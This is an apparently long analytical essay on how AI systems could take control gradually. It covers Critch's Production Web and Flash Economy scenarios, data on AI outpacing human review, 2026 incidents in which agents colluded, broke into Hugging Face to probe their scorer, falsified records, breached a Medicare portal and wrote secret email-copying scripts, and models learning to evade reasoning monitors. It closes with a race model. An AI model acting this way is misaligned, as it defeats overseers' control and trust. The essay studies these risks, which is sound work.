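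Whether the AIs need robots mostly affects the time between the loss of control and the harm. In a hypothetical example, AI systems need a billion robots to replace the human workers they depend on, and they start with 10 million. That hundredfold increase requires between six and seven doublings, which take about 6.6 years if the number of robots doubles every year and 3.3 years if it doubles every six months. Those years give people no extra chance to respond if they have already lost the ability to stop the AIs.

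The interval shrinks if the AIs can do without robots for a while. The methods Shulman listed for Patel include threatening everyone with biological weapons and offering technology to countries that cooperate. An AI could use these methods to get people to run its power stations. It would then control events long before it could survive without them, and would have less reason to kill anyone.

### What a story can show

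Shulman gave Patel a reason to write such stories. If an event is fairly likely, it should not be hard to think of particular ways it could happen, just as one can draw samples from a probability distribution. Somebody who calls a takeover probable but cannot describe a single plausible one therefore has a problem. But novelists write convincing plots about events that will almost certainly never happen, so a good story removes that objection without showing that a takeover is likely.

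Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to happen exactly as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has about a 35% chance. If each step has a 70% chance, the total falls to about 3%. A takeover could still be likely, because events that depart from one scenario may lead to the same outcome another way. But the dates in any one narrative deserve less confidence than the claim that some sequence of that kind could happen.

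Shulman recalled Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligent AI would have far better plans than any human author, so a flaw in the human's plan is little evidence of a flaw in the AI's. The argument is reasonable, but a sceptic can't do much with it because it can be used against an objection to any step. A narrative is easier to test when its author makes predictions about the period before superintelligence, such as how soon AI will automate research.

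Agreement between the narratives would be stronger evidence if they had been written independently. Kokotajlo helped with the scenarios on Astral Codex Ten, led the team that wrote *AI 2027* and belongs to the group that published the scenario about competing AIs, so these three are closer to one opinion than to three. According to 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and video versions drew millions more views. Anyone who wrote about a takeover after April 2025 had probably read *AI 2027* or heard its plot.

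Christiano's ideas are older; thezvi remarks that, apart from the timing, he might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano (2023) introduced the subject as "a little bit on the crazier end" in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to fellow researchers. He may therefore have influenced *AI 2027* more than it influenced him. Clymer finished his story before *AI 2027* appeared, but he works in the same small field and draws on the same essays and experiments.

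Some of the apparent agreement on an intermediate pace may also come from what is practical to write about. A takeover that finishes in an afternoon leaves little to narrate, and one that takes forty years requires guesses about politics and technology that few writers would defend. A story of one to five years has room for events such as committee meetings, leaks and wars.

The timing can be checked soonest. Clymer's two years end in early 2027. The year for which Christiano put the risk of takeover nearer 10% than 1% ends in November 2027, though even by his estimate a year without a takeover is most likely. Whether AI has automated most AI research by then would be more informative, since his account and *AI 2027* both depend on that happening before control is lost.

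## How an automated economy could outgrow human oversight

Humans could also lose control of AI without any system plotting against them or seizing power. A company might let software approve its purchases because the software works faster than the purchasing department, and its competitors might do the same to keep their customers. Each decision makes sense to the managers who make it, and most of these decisions benefit someone. Critch's "Production Web" scenario follows decisions like these until people can no longer reverse them.

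### Production Web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario in which technology companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that automate few of their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry, and some companies replace even their chief executives.

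The most automated firms trade more and more with one another because they respond faster and can negotiate more deals at once. Their network starts with materials, property, construction and utilities. Once manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join, the network no longer needs outside supplies. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

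The firms then start paying one another in digital currencies because banks are too slow, so auditors have no records in ordinary money to follow. Board members cannot tell whether their companies still serve people or only keep them content. The courts can do little, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers and the firms' goods are cheap and plentiful. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives threaten human survival, the firms' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

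Critch does not say when this becomes irreversible, but his details imply that it happens before that general agreement. Early on, a government could order firms to restore human managers, though prices would rise and service would slow. It loses that option once the network no longer needs outsiders but they need it to survive. A shutdown would then cut off food and power for the people officials wanted to protect. In one version, people ask their governments to close the network, but officials find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them. A single firm loses the option much sooner, once returning to human managers would bankrupt it.

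Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of losing their customers, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries loosen theirs too or fall behind. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company might not be enough, because competition would push others along the same path.

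The story explains less fully why the companies stop serving their owners. An AI that did what the shareholders wanted could run the factories at full speed, hand over the proceeds, and call a board meeting to explain where things were heading. One possible answer is that boards would tell their AI to check in less often, because a board that stops to discuss every large decision loses business to one that doesn't. Each board might wish that all of them would slow down, but it would fall behind if it did so alone. On this account, the companies could stop serving their owners even if the AI systems had no secret plans, as long as the systems followed human interests imperfectly and their errors grew as the meetings became rarer. A reader who expects nearly perfect alignment, or expects firms to agree to slow down, has good reason to doubt the ending.

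### Flash Economy

Flash Economy, Critch's faster version, is a dated scenario in which a fictional company, CoinMart, releases a digital currency along with free software that can negotiate in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), businesses made of software that arrange deals between companies and keep a share of the profit.

| Time | Event |
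|---|---|
| Day 1 | CoinMart releases the currency and the software |
| Day 60 | Dozens of DAOs are in business |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs predict the behaviour of companies and the stock market very reliably |
| Day 150 | DAOs have deals with almost every major company |
| By month 6 | Construction of large, well-defended facilities begins |
| Months 6 to 12 | One DAO gives away 10,000 houses a day, and later 100,000 |
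| Start of year two | A DAO arranges the removal of all nuclear weapons, and armed drones visit some of the leaders |
| Later | Factories that build more factories spread across the Earth and gradually ruin the human habitat |

Prosperity in the first year weakens opposition. DAOs run anonymous news sites that cover them favorably, and homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive free cars. Some religious leaders call the DAOs a miracle. Some officials worry, but the change looks beneficial, so governments respond much more slowly than they would to a pandemic.

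The best chance to stop the process comes in the first six months, when the DAOs still rely on human companies for mining and construction. But at that stage only well-connected executives and intelligence agencies can see how much business the DAOs handle. In the second half of the year everyone can see it, but shutting the DAOs down would take away free houses and food. The process becomes irreversible early in the second year, when governments have given up their strongest weapons and the DAOs can build factories without people.

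The story's ending depends on extremely fast growth. A factory takes six hours to assemble and produces five more each day, so one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Davidson and Hadshar, in their work on the industrial feedback loop, expected the first fully automated factories to take roughly a year to double. At that rate, reaching 60 million would take about 26 years. Critch takes no position on how fast this could really happen. Slower growth would delay the damage to land and water by decades and keep the DAOs dependent on human workers for longer.

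### The oversight arithmetic

Both stories assume that machines make decisions faster than people can check them. To see how quickly this could happen, suppose a firm starts with 1,000 AI-made decisions a day and reviews all of them. The number of decisions then doubles every four months, while the number that people can review grows by 10% a year.

| Months | Decisions a day | Reviews a day | Share reviewed |
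|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,032 | 52% |
| 8 | 4,000 | 1,066 | 27% |
| 12 | 8,000 | 1,100 | 14% |
| 24 | 64,000 | 1,210 | 1.9% |

If decisions double three times a year and review capacity grows 10% a year, the share of decisions reviewed after *t* years is (1.1 ÷ 8)^t. If the firm instead doubled its review capacity every year, it would still review only about 6% of decisions after two years. If it started with four times as many reviewers as it needed, it would fall behind after about eight months. Slowing the growth in decisions helps more than hiring. If decisions doubled only once a year, people would still review about 30% of them after two years.

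Nobody has measured how fast AI-made decisions are multiplying across the economy, so the four-month figure is only an illustration. It also counts all decisions equally, although reordering printer paper needs less attention than closing a factory.

### What happened to code review

Software companies are the best place to look for this pattern because they keep records of who checks what. A programmer submits each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers one company of several hundred engineers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

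The company reached the goal in ten months. By then it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, doubling roughly every eight months. The number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

Between early 2025 and early 2026, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, a sign of closer reading, fell from about 39% to about 21%. These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review and 39 had a written comment from a reviewer. A year later there were about 310, of which 99 had no human review and 65 had a written comment. Careful reviewing grew by about as much as the number of reviewers, while the number of pull requests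 with no human review grew ninefold.

The company suffered no obvious damage. The share of changes that engineers later undid fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues count this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Engineers also undo only the mistakes they notice, so a low rate of reversals is weaker evidence when fewer people check the code.

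Public code gets even less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular repositories, where programmers store a project's shared code. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had reviews only from other agents. Overall, a human left a recorded review on about 16%, though some maintainers probably read the code without leaving a comment. Checking AI's work may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Research by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval.

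### Sampling, AI reviewers and compulsory sign-off

A random sample is enough to measure how often a system makes ordinary errors. If 1% of decisions are bad, a sample of 1,000 is almost certain to include some, whether the firm makes 64,000 decisions a day or 64 million. The 1,210 daily reviews in the table would therefore measure ordinary errors very well. Sampling is much worse at catching a rare but important decision. A reviewer who checks a random 2% of decisions has a 2% chance of seeing any particular one, such as an order that gives an AI system control of a firm's backups. If a harmful plan took 50 separate decisions, the chance of sampling at least one would rise to 64%, but the reviewer would still have to recognise that decision's purpose. Firms can improve the odds by checking the riskiest decisions more often, as long as the AI cannot predict which ones people will check.

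The number of AI reviewers can grow as fast as the number of systems they check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes with no human involved. How much AI review protects a firm depends on whether the reviewer and the author make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of serious errors independently, only 1% get past both. If they come from the same model and tend to miss the same errors, close to 10% might get through. Misaligned systems could let even more through by covering for one another. A sensible compromise is for people to sample the AI reviewers' work and to use reviewers from several developers, but people would still depend mainly on AI reports for what they know about the firm.

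A law could instead require a human signature on every important decision. That would stop firms from making decisions faster than their reviewers can check them, if reviewers read what they sign. In the table, the load per reviewer grows about 53-fold in two years, so a reviewer who started with 20 minutes for each decision would end with 23 seconds. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A signature rule works better if it covers a short list of decisions, such as giving AI systems control of weapons, power grids or their own security. The rule would put firms that obey it at a disadvantage, so some might move to countries without one, as they do in Critch's story.

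### How far businesses have got

Most businesses are far from the first step of Production Web. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, were using AI in at least one part of the business around the end of 2025, based on a supplement to a Census Bureau survey. Most of these firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or computer support, and only 2% of them had cut jobs because of it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that the Census figure had reached 22% by the end of July 2026. In an earlier survey, however, about half of the firms using AI did not appear to use it for any specified task.

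Other surveys give higher numbers because they ask different people different questions. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) notes that in November 2025 the survey expanded its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries and found that about 70% of firms used AI, yet over 80% reported no impact from it in the previous three years.

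Large companies are scaling up AI agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, so competitors that hold back are not yet at a visible disadvantage. About a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI, a small example of automation taking business from other firms.

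Businesses often use AI without formal controls. In a Goldman Sachs survey of owners who had been through its small-business programme, about 74% of those using AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

Output has grown much less than the volume of AI's work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers. Those who adopted three generations of AI tools recorded 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The number of new apps in online stores rose, but total use of new apps did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages of work done by people, such as reviewing code and launching a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output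 and human effort, where zero means that neither can replace the other at all. In a hypothetical stage of production where the two count equally and human effort stays fixed, doubling AI's output raises the result by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises the result by only 26%.

For now this slows Production Web down, because firms cannot sell much more until people finish their stages of the work. But it also makes those stages the most profitable to automate next. Code review was one of them at He and colleagues' company.

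### Decades, or a few firms first

Some researchers expect automation to happen slowly enough for institutions to adjust. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and separate its progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, explains these stages with an example in which a new language model is the invention, a legal research tool built on it is the innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion takes by far the longest, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Safety rules, liability and the need to reorganise work all slow it, and a hospital can learn little from a high test score about how well a system will work on its wards.

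Much of the 2026 evidence is consistent with slow adoption. The Census figure for the share of American firms using AI for anything rose four percentage points in seven months, and at that pace it would not reach half until about the summer of 2030. Companies invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only after they had reorganised their work and trained their staff. The company in He and colleagues' study had unlimited AI budgets and a management that wanted quick results, yet AI raised output by only about 12% in code repositories created before 2022, too little to rule out chance, compared with 44% in newer ones. Old businesses contain many systems that are hard to change. If every bank, builder and power company takes years to adapt, regulators and customers will see many small failures before anything irreversible happens.

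The opposing argument is that AI companies can automate themselves without waiting for the rest of the economy. Their staff build the tools, much of their work is software, and they can use AI in research without the regulatory approval a hospital would need. When METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, fewer than a quarter of American firms used AI at all. If a few companies automated research completely, they might produce systems able to set up and run new firms. Production Web could then grow through these firms, which would have no old departments to convert, and surveys of existing firms would be a poor guide to its speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

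The reply is more convincing about how fast AI could progress than about how much everyone else would come to depend on it. A company that automates its research still has to sell to customers, buy chips and wait for building permits. If both sides are partly right, very capable systems could arrive while human staff still run most of the economy. Switching the systems off would then be much less disruptive than in Critch's story. But people would also have seen fewer of the systems' failures in everyday use, so they would have less reason to switch them off.

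### Why power stations and factories matter

An automated economy that could not run its own power stations, mines and factories would still need people. In Flash Economy, the DAOs start by making deals with mining companies and hiring about 100,000 carpenters, whom robots later replace. Until then, human workers could stop the machines by refusing to work.

Some workers would have more leverage than others. A data centre without electricity stops as soon as its backup supply runs out, but existing chips would keep working for years. If 10% failed every year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about six and a half years. If the crews of power stations and grid control rooms refused to cooperate, data centres would therefore stop within days, while a strike at chip plants would take years to have a similar effect.

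AI automation has so far gone further in offices than in factories. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations were scaling agents in computer support, compared with 3% in manufacturing. The survey counted software agents, not robots, but the gap fits the expectation that physical work will take longer to automate.

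People could have leverage over an automated economy and still be unable to control it. Workers would have to strike together, and an automated firm could offer higher wages to those who stayed. Cutting power to the machines would also cut off homes, hospitals and the payment systems that people use to buy food. The outcome would depend on which side could last longer without the other, and people's position would weaken each year as they handed over more of their own supply chains. In Production Web, the companies keep people comfortable for a while after a shutdown has become impossible, and the harm begins when the companies no longer need people.

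Time gained from slow robots is therefore useful only if people can still run essential services themselves. A government could require that human crews be able to run power stations, water works and the grid with the AI switched off. The crews would have to run them that way regularly, because people forget skills they do not use.

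## Partial warning and why it is read differently

Governments are unlikely to pay crews to practise running power stations without AI unless they think the crews might one day have to. If a loss of control took months or years, some evidence of the danger would probably reach governments in time, but it might not persuade them. Plenty of such evidence appeared in 2026, and people who read the same reports came to opposite conclusions.

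### Kinds of warning

Tests often give the earliest warning. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes tried to trick people to achieve their goals. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

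Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects future versions to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. A sceptic could still dismiss bad behaviour in a test as the product of an artificial situation.

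Incidents that affect outsiders are harder to dismiss, but they mix the AI's behaviour with its operators' mistakes. They can also become so common that few people follow them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March, according to Hindustan Times. The rise could mean that agents were behaving worse, that more were in use, or that people were reporting more.

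Leaks and public statements by staff are another source of partial warning. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 from a leaked memo. In reality, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a statement reflects evidence inside the company or one employee's judgement.

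Measured acceleration, such as METR's finding about Anthropic, is evidence of how much time people have, but it does not show whether AI systems would try to take control. Christiano worries about speed partly because, as he told Patel, risk assessment is probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

### Why one incident can widen a disagreement

Suppose an incident is three times likelier if AI is dangerous than if it is not. For example, it might have a 30% chance of happening in a given year in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then triples the odds that AI is dangerous:

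*new odds = old odds × 3*

Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. The incident raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The table applies the same rule to three people and to further incidents of equal strength.

| Starting belief | After 1 incident | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
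| 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 45% | 71% |

All three people respond correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between the first person and the last grows from 49 percentage points to 72 after one incident and 82 after two. It falls below its original size only after the fifth incident.

The gap matters when people have to act. Suppose three people would each support a halt once they thought the danger was more than 60% likely. None does at the start, but the first does after one incident, the second after three and the third after five. With an incident every two months, the third person would join eight months after the first, about twice the time between the safety memo and the point of no return in *AI 2027*. Governments split in a similar way over early reports of COVID-19.

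The example makes agreement look easier than it is, because it treats every incident as independent. Five incidents with the same cause, such as a fault in one company's test software, should count for little more than one.

People also disagree about the factor of three. If testing was so careless that an incident was 90% likely with dangerous AI and 80% likely with harmless AI, the odds would rise by only an eighth. The person at 50% would move to 53%, and the person at 10% to 11%. Much of the argument over the 2026 incidents is about which calculation is closer to the truth.

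### The attack on Hugging Face

Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, traces the July attack back to May. OpenAI was then training a model to work with other agents and to keep trying at tasks that seemed impossible. It sometimes set tasks that really were impossible by mistake. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Patel counts three such groups over three months, each new one forming after the previous one was gone, while staff remained mostly unaware of how far the activity had spread.

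Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI to understand what the agents were doing. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* puts the traffic at more than 70,000 messages.

According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to steal the answers to their test, because within hours they had found a way to cheat on all the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it could see that they had cheated, so they tried to learn how it worked and to make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 agents joined the attack, and the reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to find out about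 the scorer.

More than 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, though the examples the investigators found were easy to spot. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Even Cotra, who investigated the episode, misunderstood it at first. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she recalls assuming that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had created several helpers. Her findings led her to call the case a major warning shot and possibly the last.

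The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or the break-in to the company's own systems that continued after 13 July. One commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also reached real systems during security tests. By September it had disclosed four cases, and in each one it had connected the test to the internet by mistake. One model mistook a real business for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a harmful software package that real computers installed. A third broke into unrelated accounts but then stopped. These cases suggest that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had a containment problem, but they don't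 show that the models were trying to escape.

In September, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had got past the controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and opened files that were not public. No patient records were found among them. On 16 September, Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) covered another batch of cases. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) described them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework.

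The known total grew much larger when California sued OpenAI on 16 November and counted at least 80 incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state says that agents entered government databases holding sensitive health information, which sounds more serious than entering a statistics portal with no patient records. No court has tested the state's allegations. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the state also claims that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of break-ins, most of them not previously public.

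More cases have followed since October:

- On 20 October, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI for confidential information. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that the researchers had set an impossible task and told the agents never to give up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm.
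- On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them.
- In December, Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to get its cloud credentials. Related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). An agent can attack without supervision and still be working for a criminal, so a case like this is weaker evidence of lost control.

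### The time between event and disclosure

An incident can warn people only after somebody discovers it and tells them. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and made its role public on 21 July, only ten days after the attack began, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). But the message boards dated from May, and OpenAI did not describe that earlier history until August. The public likewise did not hear of the Medicare case until September.

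Longer delays are normal. The security company Manifold studied 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The true figure may be higher, since the list leaves out undisclosed incidents. In *AI 2027*, a 70-day delay would take up more than half of the four months between the memo and the point of no return.

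Disclosure may still leave the cause unclear. Only 24% of the reports Manifold studied fully explained the root cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address it. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

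### A takeover attempt or a badly contained test

Christiano compares the July case to a takeover attempt because of the steps the agents took. They had a goal they could not reach by permitted means. They found one another, pooled their discoveries, hid evidence, broke into an outside company and seized some of the computers that ran their own evaluation. He thinks stronger systems could also come to see humans as obstacles and aim for full control, which these agents did not. Some readers thought the case closely matched earlier warnings. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called it "exactly what has been predicted".

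Others attribute the same events to OpenAI's training and testing, saying the company trained a model to be extremely persistent, gave it impossible tasks and failed to isolate it. OpenAI called the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks without a safe exit and gaps in the safeguards on internal tests. A reader's comment on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* similarly suggests that a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever is judging it.

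The second explanation is simpler, but it does not refute the first. In Christiano's account, too, the agents begin by trying to get a high score, and they need not hate people or want power for its own sake. The two sides disagree about whether stronger agents trained in the same way would come to treat people as they treated the scorer. The July transcripts can't settle this, because the agents believed the obstacle was a machine. They rarely tried to deceive humans, which is some comfort, but they may have seen little reason to.

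Later incidents do little to settle which reading is right. The Trajectory Labs case involved another company's agents, which makes a fault specific to OpenAI less likely. But it also involved an impossible task and orders not to stop, so it supports the view that such conditions cause the problem. The email scripts are harder to explain by those conditions, since OpenAI did not trace them to an impossible task.

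In the lawsuit, California blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. If that is the cause, the problem would be easier to solve at other laboratories. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, which, if true, is more worrying than California's accusation.

Concern about the episode extended beyond critics of AI companies. OpenAI called it "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world", as quoted in AND Magazine's *Part 2*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander describes Roon, a well-known OpenAI researcher, as seeming spooked. People who agree that an event was a warning shot can still disagree about whether it warned of poor test security or of a future takeover. The first is a reason for better isolation, while the second might justify slowing AI development.

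### Fixes that teach concealment

After an incident, a developer will usually train its model not to repeat the behaviour. This can remove the warning without removing its cause.

In an invented example, a model can solve 20 out of 100 hard tasks honestly. It could also cheat on all 100, either crudely or carefully. The developer's checker catches 95 of the crude cheats but only 30 of the careful ones, and training rewards every answer the checker accepts. Honest work therefore earns 20 rewards, crude cheating 5 and careful cheating 70. If the model finds the careful method during training, the rewards will favour it. Detected cheats would fall from 95 to 30, and the developer's staff might think that training had mostly fixed the problem, even though the model would still be cheating on every task.

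For honesty to earn more reward than cheating, the checker would have to catch more than 80 of the careful cheats. The developer could also change the rewards. If the model earned three-quarters of a reward for truthfully reporting that it could not solve a task, honest work would earn 20 + 60 = 80. Rewarding these reports might therefore do more than adding another layer of monitoring, because the model would have less reason to cheat.

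Some evidence suggests that models respond to penalties this way. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Those results are consistent with fixes teaching models to hide their behaviour, but a more capable model might be better at evasion without having learned this from a fix. According to thezvi, monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

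A fix can also create a new fault. OpenAI suspects but is not certain that the email scripts came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, hostile instructions hidden in the text a model reads.

Clarke and Martin, who compared the seven takeover scenarios, concluded that the effect of patching depends on how hard it is to make AI systems safe. If small corrections are enough, a company that patches each fault will end up with safe systems. If the problem is much harder, competent patching removes the small accidents but leaves systems that behave well only until they have a chance to do otherwise. The failure then comes later, when those systems are more capable and people depend on them more.

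Suppose that a poorly patched system would fail in 2027, when a company could switch it off with no worse result than a bad quarter. With better patches, the failure might not happen until 2029, when the system runs payments and freight. The two extra years would help if researchers used them to find the underlying cause, but they would make things worse if officials took the lack of accidents as proof of safety.

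An AI that is far-sighted enough might hide without being trained to. Clarke and Martin's example of a warning shot is a factory's AI colluding with the AI that audits it. If both systems expected people to discover the collusion eventually, they would wait to collude until discovery no longer mattered, and there would be no warning. A year without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the systems are better at planning.

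### Disasters that weaken the response

Larger accidents would be harder to ignore, but they could also damage the institutions that have to respond. Clarke and Martin's examples include AI advisers that mislead politicians, surveillance systems that fail and autonomous weapons that malfunction. A ministry recovering from such a failure has less money, fewer trusted staff and less public confidence to restrain the next AI system. To be useful, a warning shot would have to be serious enough to persuade doubters without disabling the people who would organise a response.

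False alarms also reduce trust. In November 2026 technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security secretary, said on television that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible. He also said he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced the aviation failure to a router installation, the bank reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a lack of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK. People who heard superintelligence suggested as the cause now have a reason to discount the next such suggestion, even if it is correct.

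## Races between companies and between states

A developer that takes a warning seriously still has to decide what to do about competitors that do not. When events take months or a few years, a lead of a few months over those competitors is worth protecting, and a single pause can use it up. The exact length of a lead matters little when a takeover happens overnight or over several decades.

Companies would also have time to respond to each other's shortcuts. If one company drops a month of testing, a rival may drop six weeks to keep up, and the first may then cut even more testing.

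### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out where such cuts would end. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The highest score wins:

*score = c − s*

The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The higher *µ* is, the more the race depends on capability and the less on skimping on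 safety.

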